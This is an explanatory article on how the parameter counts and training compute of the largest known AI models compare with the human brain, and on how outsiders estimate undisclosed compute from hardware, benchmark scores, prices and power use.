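# How the largest publicly known AI systems compare in size with the human brain, and why so little training compute is disclosed

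## What do "size" and "training compute" measure in an AI model?

The size of an artificial intelligence (AI) model usually means its number of parameters, the numerical values that the model adjusts while it learns. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to adjust them. Chip makers, journalists and forecasters compare these figures with rough estimates for the human brain to judge how close machines have come to its scale. However, the developers of many leading commercial models publish neither figure.

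### Parameters, tokens and training

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. According to *Explaining LLM* (Rijo, 2026), the model trains on a vast amount of text to predict the next token. To write a reply, it predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The simplest kind of layer turns a list of N numbers into a list of M numbers. Every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the layer needs N × M weights, which are parameters. Most language models descend from the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. One block in that model widens a list of 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and then narrows it back to 1,024. *Estimation*,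 the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, counts 2 × 1,024 × 4,096, or about 8.4 million, parameters in this block. Adding up all the layers in the same way gives about 210 million parameters, close to the 213 million that the Google researchers reported. According to the University of New Mexico, roughly half the parameters of a typical mid-sized model are in blocks of this kind, and about 38% are in the attention layers, which let each token draw on information from other tokens.

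Anyone who has the model file can count its parameters. The count stays the same however heavily people use the model, and even if an engineer stores each value with fewer digits to save space. It is a poor guide to ability. Claessens (2026), in *Un paramètre d'IA, qu'est-ce que c'est*, points out that one model can have ten times the parameters of another and give no better answers.

A training run begins with the parameters at more or less random values. The computer takes a stretch of text and calculates the model's prediction for each next token (the forward pass). It compares these predictions with the actual tokens, then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error (the backward pass). It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with more text. A large model is trained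 on trillions of tokens this way. After training, the developer keeps the parameters fixed. Running the finished model is called inference, and it needs only the forward pass.

Training compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training, excluding earlier experiments and later use. Exactly what to include is somewhat debatable. Epoch AI includes the compute used to train any earlier model that a developer built upon, but records fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, often for a particular purpose) in a separate column.

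### A total and a rate

The unit of this arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. In the plain layer above, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass costs about two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much again, an approximation that Epoch AI shares with *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), a paper on how language models scale. Two plus four makes six, and hence the usual rule of thumb:

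training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule is approximate. In a standard attention layer, the arithmetic per token grows with the length of the text, as the formulas in *LLaDA MoE v2* show, but the number of parameters stays the same. Long documents therefore take more compute per token than the rule implies.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of the 2017 transformer by adding up the operations layer by layer. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in all, and the total came to about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. In scientific notation, the raised number is the number of zeros, so 10⁶ is a million, 10⁹ a billion, 10¹² a trillion, and 7 × 10¹⁸ is a 7 followed by eighteen zeros. Technical sources often write the same number as 7e18. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand, and half an order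 of magnitude is a factor of about three. Comparisons with the brain are usually so uncertain that only the exponent matters much.

FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, and it measures how fast a machine works. It differs from FLOP in the same way that kilometres per hour differ from kilometres.

ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020, makes a convenient example. Its developers said that they had trained the largest version for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip over 2,500 days. A V100 can reach 125 trillion FLOP/s on paper. Chips in large training runs typically manage 30–50% of their paper speed, because they spend time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI assumed 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

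2,500 × 86,400 s × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

One chip would need almost seven years to get through that. A cluster of 2,500 chips would need a day. The cluster's rate is 2,500 times higher, yet the training compute is identical. (It is also about three orders of magnitude more than the 2017 transformer took.)

The press uses "flops" both as the plural of FLOP and as an abbreviation for the rate, operations per second. When a chip maker advertises "exaflops", it means units of 10¹⁸ operations per second. Chips can process less precise numbers faster than more precise ones, but Epoch AI counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

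### Total and active parameters

The rule of thumb assumes that every token passes through every parameter, as it does in a dense model. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters.

The design replaces the feed-forward block in a layer (the widening and narrowing block described earlier) with many such blocks. Each is called an "expert", although it is just a block of weights. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes how the layer uses them. A small component, the router, takes the token's current list of numbers and calculates a score for every expert. Only the few experts with the highest scores run. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The router may choose quite different experts for the next token.

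Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is a model of this type. It is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and count them. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active parameters, so each token uses a little under 4% of the model. All but one of its 93 layers contain experts. In each of those layers, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two further "shared" experts run for every token.

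The number of active parameters determines the compute needed per token. At two FLOP per parameter, Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters require about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and using the total parameter count by mistake would overstate this 27 times. Memory depends on the total, because the router might send the next token to any expert, so all of them must be available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about an older model, Mixtral, and also links the amount of knowledge a model can store to its total parameters. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* calculates that Kimi K3 needs about 5.56 terabytes of storage at two bytes per parameter.

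Even an exact count of active parameters depends on convention, such as whether to include the input embedding, the table that gives each token its starting list of numbers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 31,749,975,232 parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it, a difference of 13%. Looking up a row in the table takes no multiplication or addition, so it makes sense to exclude the table when estimating arithmetic, but its values are learned and can reasonably be counted as part of the model's size. The 13% difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

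Kimi K3's size is public, but Moonshot has not published how many tokens it trained the model on or how many chip-hours it used, as Wallstreetcn notes. The rule of thumb for training compute needs both parameters and tokens, so it can't be applied to Kimi K3 without the token count.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, receive signals from one another through junctions called synapses. If the combined input pushes the voltage across a neuron's membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, which travels to the synapses it forms with other cells. Synapses differ in how strongly they pass on signals, and their strengths change with experience, which is the main reason people liken them to parameters.

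Artificial neural networks resemble the brain partly because of their origins, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces to a simplified model of the neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that a network of such devices could carry out simple calculations. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* explains that an artificial neuron's output typically depends only on its present inputs, whereas a biological neuron's voltage and firing rate also depend on its recent inputs. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, reports on a study that likens single human neurons to small computers, far more capable than those of rodents because of their extensive branches and highly reactive synapses. A chip's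 data sheet states its FLOP/s, but measuring a neuron's computation requires first deciding which of its activities count as computation.

### Three ways to compare

The simplest comparison is between the number of parameters in a model and the number of synapses in a brain. Both are counts of adjustable connections, and neither involves time. For a mixture-of-experts model, the natural figure to use is total parameters, including inactive ones, because inactive synapses are counted too. The comparison gives some indication of how much a system might store, but not of how fast it works or how much compute it took to train.

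A second comparison is between the rates at which a model and a brain run, both in FLOP/s. It requires an estimate of the brain's rate and a decision about what counts as one AI. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 10¹³ FLOP/s when it writes 50 tokens a second for one user. A data centre serving 100,000 such users at once with the same model performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is five orders of magnitude more.

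The third comparison is between a model's training compute and a brain's lifetime compute, meaning the operations a brain performs from birth to adulthood, taken here as 30 years. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so the lifetime total is roughly a billion times the brain's rate per second, and any error in the rate causes a proportional error in the total. Because a brain learns while it works, its lifetime total also includes everyday running, which a model's training compute leaves out. If the imaginary model trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training compute would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, however many people used it afterwards.

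These comparisons can give different results for the same model. Adding experts raises the total parameter count but can leave the arithmetic per token almost unchanged. Training for twice as long doubles the training compute without changing the parameter count or the compute needed to run the model.

This is why a claim that some AI is "more powerful than the human brain" has no definite meaning by itself. The phrase circulated in June 2025, when Meta was reported to be setting up a lab to build superintelligence. The New York Times' *Meta Is Building a Superintelligence Lab. What Is That?* called superintelligence a loosely defined term that generally means "a machine that is more powerful than the human brain". Fortune (2025) set a far higher bar for superintelligence, the collective intelligence of humanity. The neuroscientist Dean Burnett (2025), in *This article is more powerful than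 the human brain*, took the wording literally. Power is the rate of energy use, and the brain runs on about 20 watts while a typical language model needs orders of magnitude more, so he argued, partly as a joke, that every working model is already more powerful than a brain. The phrase allows that reading. It also leaves open whether the machine should have more parameters than a brain has synapses, run at a higher rate, or have taken more computation to train. Any one of these could be true without the other two, and none would establish that the machine is smarter.

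Some claims specify which quantities they compare. In 2022 the British chip company Graphcore announced a computer that would "surpass the parametric capacity of the brain", as its founders Toon and Knowles put it. They said the brain has more than 100 trillion parameters, evidently counting synapses, and The Decoder reported that the planned machine would support models of up to 500 trillion. This claim can be checked, but it covers only the size of model the computer could support, not the size of any model that had been trained. TechRadar's *The world's largest chip is creating AI networks* blurred this distinction with a headline about networks "larger than the human brain", above an article about Cerebras hardware that could support them.

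Graphcore's plan also included a computing rate of ten exaflops, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The founders gave no rate for the brain, so the plan does not make the second comparison; their announcement compared parameters. Knowles, however, told AIwire (2022) that the aim was a machine to surpass "the capability of a human brain", and conceded that the company did not know exactly what that would take.

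## How large are the largest AI models known to the public?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Outsiders estimate that it took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 50 million times the training compute of OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is one of the largest models whose parameters anyone can count. The true maximums could be well above these figures, because the developers of many leading models publish too little for anyone to rank them.

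### The public records

Most public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI's database, which lists over 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950. Epoch's staff find models through literature reviews, conference papers, press releases and a weekly automated search, and generally expect to add a major model within two weeks of its release. They mark a model as "notable" if it improved on the state of the art, gathered many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically important or cost more than a million dollars to train. They call a model "frontier" if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released.

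On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run data on many subjects, announced a new page on notable AI models. It counted 1,102 models, about half of which had no figure for training compute, and many of those were the newest leading models. The page, *Notable AI models*, separates developers' reported figures from Epoch AI's estimates. It defines training compute as pre-training (the long first stage, on general text) plus fine-tuning. This definition matters more than it used to because developers now put a good deal of computation into the later stages of training. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment.

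The third record is Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. It counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one. The United States accounted for 50 and China for 30. These numbers come from a snapshot of Epoch AI's database taken on 12 February 2026, and the report cautions that the database is a manual selection rather than a complete count. Because all three records rely on Epoch AI's data, any error in it also appears in the Our World in Data and Stanford figures, and their agreement is not additional evidence.

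Training-compute figures were already missing for many models released in 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found one for 44 of that year's 70 notable base models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched for every model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and identified 33. It could not give a figure for eight of those, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. It could not tell whether another 22 models had reached the threshold.

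The notability test also leaves out models. Epoch AI considered only 156 notable out of at least 324 that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025. This hardly affects the top of the list, because a very large model is unlikely to go unnoticed once its developer releases it, but the list would not include a model that a company keeps entirely secret.

### The largest training runs

Every figure in the table below is an outside estimate by Epoch AI. Our World in Data published the estimate for Astra in December 2026. The figures dated September 2025 come from a model-by-model table by Epoch AI whose last entry is from that month. Epoch AI assigned the confidence labels in its mid-2025 search, in some cases to a different figure from the one shown here.

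| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Date of figure | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Sept 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Dec 2026 | None given with the figure |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Sept 2025 | None given with the figure |
| Grok 3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Sept 2025 | High-precision (for an earlier 4.6 × 10²⁶) |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Feb 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Sept 2025 | Low-precision (for an earlier 6.4 × 10²⁵) |
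| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Mid-2025 | Speculative |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Meta | Apr 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Sept 2025 | High-precision, but preliminary |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Sept 2025 | Low-precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Sept 2025 | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Sept 2025 | High-precision |

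The table may omit models released after September 2025 that belong between Astra and the bottom row, so it is not a complete ranking for December 2026. Our World in Data noted that the seven largest models with estimates all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may be missing from that group only because nobody has a usable figure for its recent models. Epoch AI guessed the training compute of Claude Opus 4 from that of a smaller relative, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken 1–4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, reasoned that the larger Opus 4 must have taken more, and settled on 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its later table has no entry for Opus 4.

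Epoch AI's database now grades its entries as Confident, Likely or Speculative. Each grade stands for a 90% confidence interval, which Our World in Data gives as a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, respectively. If Astra's figure were Confident, the true value would probably lie between 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it were Speculative, the range would run from 3 × 10²⁵, which is below every other model in the table, to 3 × 10²⁸. A Confident grade requires specific technical details from a reliable source, such as how many chips ran for how many days. In press accounts of Astra's launch, OpenAI gave a rough number of chips but no duration, so a grade of Likely or Speculative seems more probable.

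The order at the top is therefore less certain than it looks in the table. The estimate for Astra is 1.9 times the one for Grok 4, and even a figure graded Confident can be off by more than that. Each grade also describes only the least certain of a model's recorded values, so a model with well-documented compute can get a poor grade because its parameter count is a guess.

Epoch AI's revisions suggest how large the errors in its estimates can be. In mid-2025 it estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and within months it more than tripled that estimate. It lowered its estimate for Grok 3 by about a quarter. The old numbers are still online, as is a summary in which Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so two people citing the same organisation can disagree.

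### From GPT-1 to Astra

OpenAI's GPT series is the longest run of comparable models from one developer. Epoch AI's table lists training compute of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for GPT-1 in June 2018, 1.9 × 10²¹ for GPT-2 in February 2019 and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in May 2020, a 17,000-fold increase in two years. Training compute then grew in smaller, slower steps, to 2.6 × 10²⁴ for GPT-3.5 in November 2022, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 2.1 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The estimate for Astra is 4.5 times that for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

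*Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a New York Times article translated by the Italian magazine Internazionale, follows the same series and matches these figures except for GPT-2, which it puts at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even for this 2019 model, published estimates differ by a factor of more than two.

The average growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Training compute grew about 8.6-fold a year from GPT-1 to Astra, but about 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to Astra. GPT-1 was small for its time, and GPT-3 was nearly three times as large as any earlier model, so neither rate fairly represents the field.

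Epoch AI avoids this problem by fitting a trend to many models. It plots the logarithm of training compute against release date and draws the best-fitting straight line, whose slope gives the yearly growth. Our World in Data reports growth of about 4.3-fold a year for all notable models since 2010, which means a doubling about every 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

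The two rates describe different groups of models over different periods. The notable models include weather forecasters, protein models and university projects, many of them far from the frontier. For example, training Google DeepMind's weather model FGN, from June 2025, took 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training Grok 4, from a month later, took about 50,000 times as much. Both models count equally in the trend for notable models, but only Grok 4 could affect the trend for frontier language models.

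The choice of 2020 as a starting date also matters, because language models had until then been catching up with the largest models of other kinds. Epoch AI found that they caught up around the middle of 2020, and that their growth then slowed to about 5-fold a year. Individual models fit this account. The largest new model in October 2019 was AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II and trained with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Google's T5-11B, a language model from the same month, took less than a third of that. GPT-3 passed AlphaStar seven months later.

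The difference between 4.3 and 5 is small given the uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of 4.7-fold a year from 428 notable models, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2, though the summary at the top of the same page gave 4.4. For frontier language models, its interval is 4 to 6. These intervals overlap, and Epoch AI has recommended summarising the growth of both groups as 4- to 5-fold a year.

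It is harder to say whether the largest runs are still growing that fast. Astra came out 14 months after Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, the record would have risen more than sixfold in that time, but it did not quite double. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, but its table from that September had three. Growth may have slowed, but it is also quite plausible that larger runs took place and nobody has a figure for them, since so many of the newest leading models are missing from the data.

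### The largest parameter counts

Outsiders know even less about parameter counts than about training compute. Training compute can be estimated from evidence such as the size of a cluster, but a closed model's parameters are visible only to its developer. Stanford HAI found that the largest reported counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but cautioned that this probably understates the real growth because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing theirs.

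The later Kimi K3 is well above that level. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a 1-trillion-parameter model according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, October 2026).

There are guesses and rumours about the sizes of closed models. Nesov, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, estimated that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 probably have multiple trillions of parameters, based on the memory of the machines that serve them. OpenAI's Astra is rumoured to have 10 trillion, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size.

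| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 10 trillion | Unknown | Rumour |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | "Multiple trillions" each | Unknown | Outsider's guess |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Model card, open weights |
| Mistral Large 4 | Oct 2026 | About 1 trillion | Not given in the report | Press report, open weights |
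| PaLM | Apr 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | Reported by Google |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 480 billion | 35 billion | Reported by Alibaba, open weights |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | Reported by Meta, open weights |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Reported by OpenAI |

The largest publicly confirmed parameter count has grown more slowly than training compute. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which came out six years earlier. Over about the same period, the highest compute estimate for a training run grew about 3,000-fold.

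Models also rank differently by parameter count than by training compute. PaLM has a third more parameters than Llama 3.1-405B, but by Epoch AI's figures Meta used 15 times as much compute to train Llama. Qwen3-Coder also has more parameters than Llama but took less than a twentieth of the compute, partly because only 35 billion of its parameters are active.

### The machines behind the largest runs

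OpenAI has disclosed more about Astra's hardware than about the model itself. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI told reporters Astra was built on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at its Stargate site in Texas. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Stratechery that it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000.

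PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) is inconsistent about the unit. The headline gives the number in GPUs, but in the text the head of Nvidia refers to more than 100,000 "server racks". Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so that would mean over 7 million GPUs. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's entire computing capacity in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, an older and slower Nvidia chip, and about half of that went to serving users. "Racks" must therefore be a slip, as Brockman's statement confirms. PC Gamer also reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor.

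Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI measures data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match their computing capacity. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. Epoch AI estimated it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In an earlier Epoch AI summary, the largest was a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with roughly 700,000. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

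A company can divide a data centre's capacity among many jobs, so the figure does not show how large any model is. But if all of Colossus 2 worked on one training run at 30–50% of its theoretical speed, it could match Astra's estimated training compute in roughly two to three and a half weeks. This estimate uses an H100's theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second.

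## How can outsiders estimate training compute that a developer has not published?

Outsiders can estimate training compute by counting the operations that a model's size and training data require, or by working out how much arithmetic the developer's chips could have done in the time they ran. With good inputs, either method should get within a factor of about three of the true figure. For most leading closed models those inputs are missing, so estimators instead use test scores, prices, spending and power use, and their estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

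### Counting the operations

Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever a developer has published enough to do so, because the count doesn't depend on how busy the chips were. The formula is the rule of thumb for training compute with one more factor:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens in the dataset × passes over the data

The backward pass accounts for four of the six FLOP, twice as many as the forward pass, because it involves two calculations for every weight. One finds how the error would change with that weight, which the computer uses to adjust the weight. The other finds how the error would change with the input that the weight multiplies, which the computer uses when it moves back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition.

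For Llama 3.1-405B, Epoch AI worked from the parameter count and the size of the dataset. Its figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ parameters × 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Llama is a dense model, so the formula uses all of its parameters, but for a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3 it uses only the active ones. If Kimi K3 had been trained on, say, 20 trillion tokens, its active parameters would give about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of Llama's figure. Using its total parameters would give 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wrongly put it level with Grok 3.

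This method is limited because few developers of the largest models publish both parameter count and dataset size. In mid-2025, Epoch AI used the method for only seven of the 33 models it had identified as trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. None of the seven came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI.

### Chips and days

If the developer has mentioned its hardware, an estimator can multiply four numbers:

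training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve, usually 30–50% in a large run. Epoch AI used this formula to estimate that training ImageGPT took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI had reported the chip time, 2,500 V100-days, but Epoch AI had to assume both the 30% utilisation and the number format. It chose the chip's 16-bit speed because it thought a major company would probably have used that format in 2020. At 50% utilisation the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, less than twice as large.

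A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers trained the medical model on one V100 chip for a week, but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised fast circuits. Epoch AI says this leaves a fourfold uncertainty in the compute estimate, even though the chip and duration are known exactly.

The estimate for GPT-4 is based on leaked data. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggests that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. If the chips averaged about a third of that peak over 95 days, the total would match Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the leaked data fits that figure well.

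OpenAI has not said how long GPT-6 Astra's run took, but an outsider can run the formula backwards and ask how long 100,000 chips would need to perform the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. PC Gamer quotes the head of Nvidia as saying that the chips were Grace Blackwells. Each can reach about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, or roughly twice as many with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, the whole cluster performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the run would take 9.4 million seconds, or 109 days. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

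| Utilisation | Duration with 16-bit numbers | Duration with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 145 days | 73 days |
| 40% | 109 days | 54 days |
| 50% | 87 days | 44 days |

All of these run lengths are believable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's run took 90 to 165 days, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Astra's estimate does not imply a two-year run, which would have made it suspicious.

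This is a weak check, though. Our World in Data published the figure of 9.4 × 10²⁶ without showing how it was calculated. If Epoch AI got it by assuming a duration for 100,000 chips, running the formula backwards only recovers that assumed duration. Even if OpenAI announced that the run took exactly 100 days, the same uncertainty about utilisation and number format would leave estimates ranging from 6.5 × 10²⁶ to 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

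### Working back from test scores

When neither the data nor the hardware is known, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from how well a model performs. It collects the scores of models whose compute is known on standard tests (benchmarks), such as MMLU and GPQA, which consist of exam-style questions. For each benchmark, it plots the scores against training compute and fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom, where models do little better than guessing, and flat again near a perfect score. To estimate another model's compute, Epoch AI reads off the compute at which the curve reaches that model's score. It does this for every available benchmark and takes the median of the estimates.

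A benchmark score near the top of the curve is a poor guide to compute, because a tiny difference in score there corresponds to a large difference in compute. Taking the median over several benchmarks helps if at least some of them are still hard for the model.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the curves to the others, and estimating the compute of the omitted model, which was already known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate was 13% too high for Alibaba's Qwen-2, about a third too low for Llama 3.1-405B, and 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-v2. Epoch AI also tried leaving out the whole Llama 3 family, so that the fit included no closely related models. The three estimates then ranged from half the true value to about three times it.

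That is a respectable result for a method that needs no information from the developer. But the method could not be tested on the models it is meant for, because their compute is secret. If the companies that withhold these figures have better training methods, their models will score higher for the same compute, and the curve will overstate how much they used. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because algorithms had improved since the other models were released, which would have made the estimate too high.

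Efficiency can differ by much more than a factor of five. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute, measured by how well each model predicts unseen text. The saving was 45-fold on research papers, 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on worked mathematics problems. Anyone who inferred Magic's compute from these results by assuming DeepSeek's efficiency would have overestimated it by a similar factor.

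The method also fails for "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of working before they answer. This extra computation raises their scores, so the curve would overestimate their training compute. This is why Epoch AI had no figures for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most leading models now reason in this way, so benchmark scores are of little use for estimating the training compute of the newest ones.

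Compute estimates derived from benchmark scores can't be used as evidence of how compute affects benchmark scores, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from that kind of analysis.

### Satellite images, prices and power

Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 show how much a figure can change when better evidence turns up. In mid-2025, it inferred from benchmarks that training took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It later estimated that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and that training lasted 90 to 165 days. The smallest cluster running for the shortest time at 30% utilisation would give about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest running for the longest time at 50% would give about 7 × 10²⁶. The benchmark figure is below this range, while Epoch AI's current estimate, 2.1 × 10²⁶, is within it.

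When a developer reveals what a model cost to train, outsiders can divide that cost by the hourly price of a chip to get chip-hours, then apply the hardware formula. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If the cost was $30 million, at an assumed $2 an hour it would buy 15 million H100-hours, which at 40% utilisation yields about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the model took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimated Mistral Large's training compute in the same way, using the rental prices of the cloud company Scaleway.

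Outsiders can roughly estimate a model's size from its price and speed. Each new token requires arithmetic with every active parameter, so a larger model is generally slower and more expensive to run on the same chips. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, says that Epoch AI has used the cost of running a model and its output speed to approximate its size. These estimates can be wrong because a company may set its prices to undercut a rival, or serve fewer users per chip to make replies faster. Even with a correct parameter count, outsiders would still need the number of training tokens to use the formula.

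Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity from its power use. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with Epoch AI's standard allowances for the rest of the server (a factor of 1.82) and for cooling and other losses (1.08). At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts would run roughly 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, because it allows for the newer chips in OpenAI's mix, which do more arithmetic per watt.

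Epoch AI checked this against press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and got a broadly similar answer. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily over the year from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the spending works out to about $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, a plausible price for a very large customer.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of five developers' computing capacity. The table shows the estimates for December 2025, with the main evidence that Epoch AI had described in May 2026.

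| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity reported by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's total chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo, reported spending and a campus in Indiana |
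| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's total chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Two data centres in Memphis |

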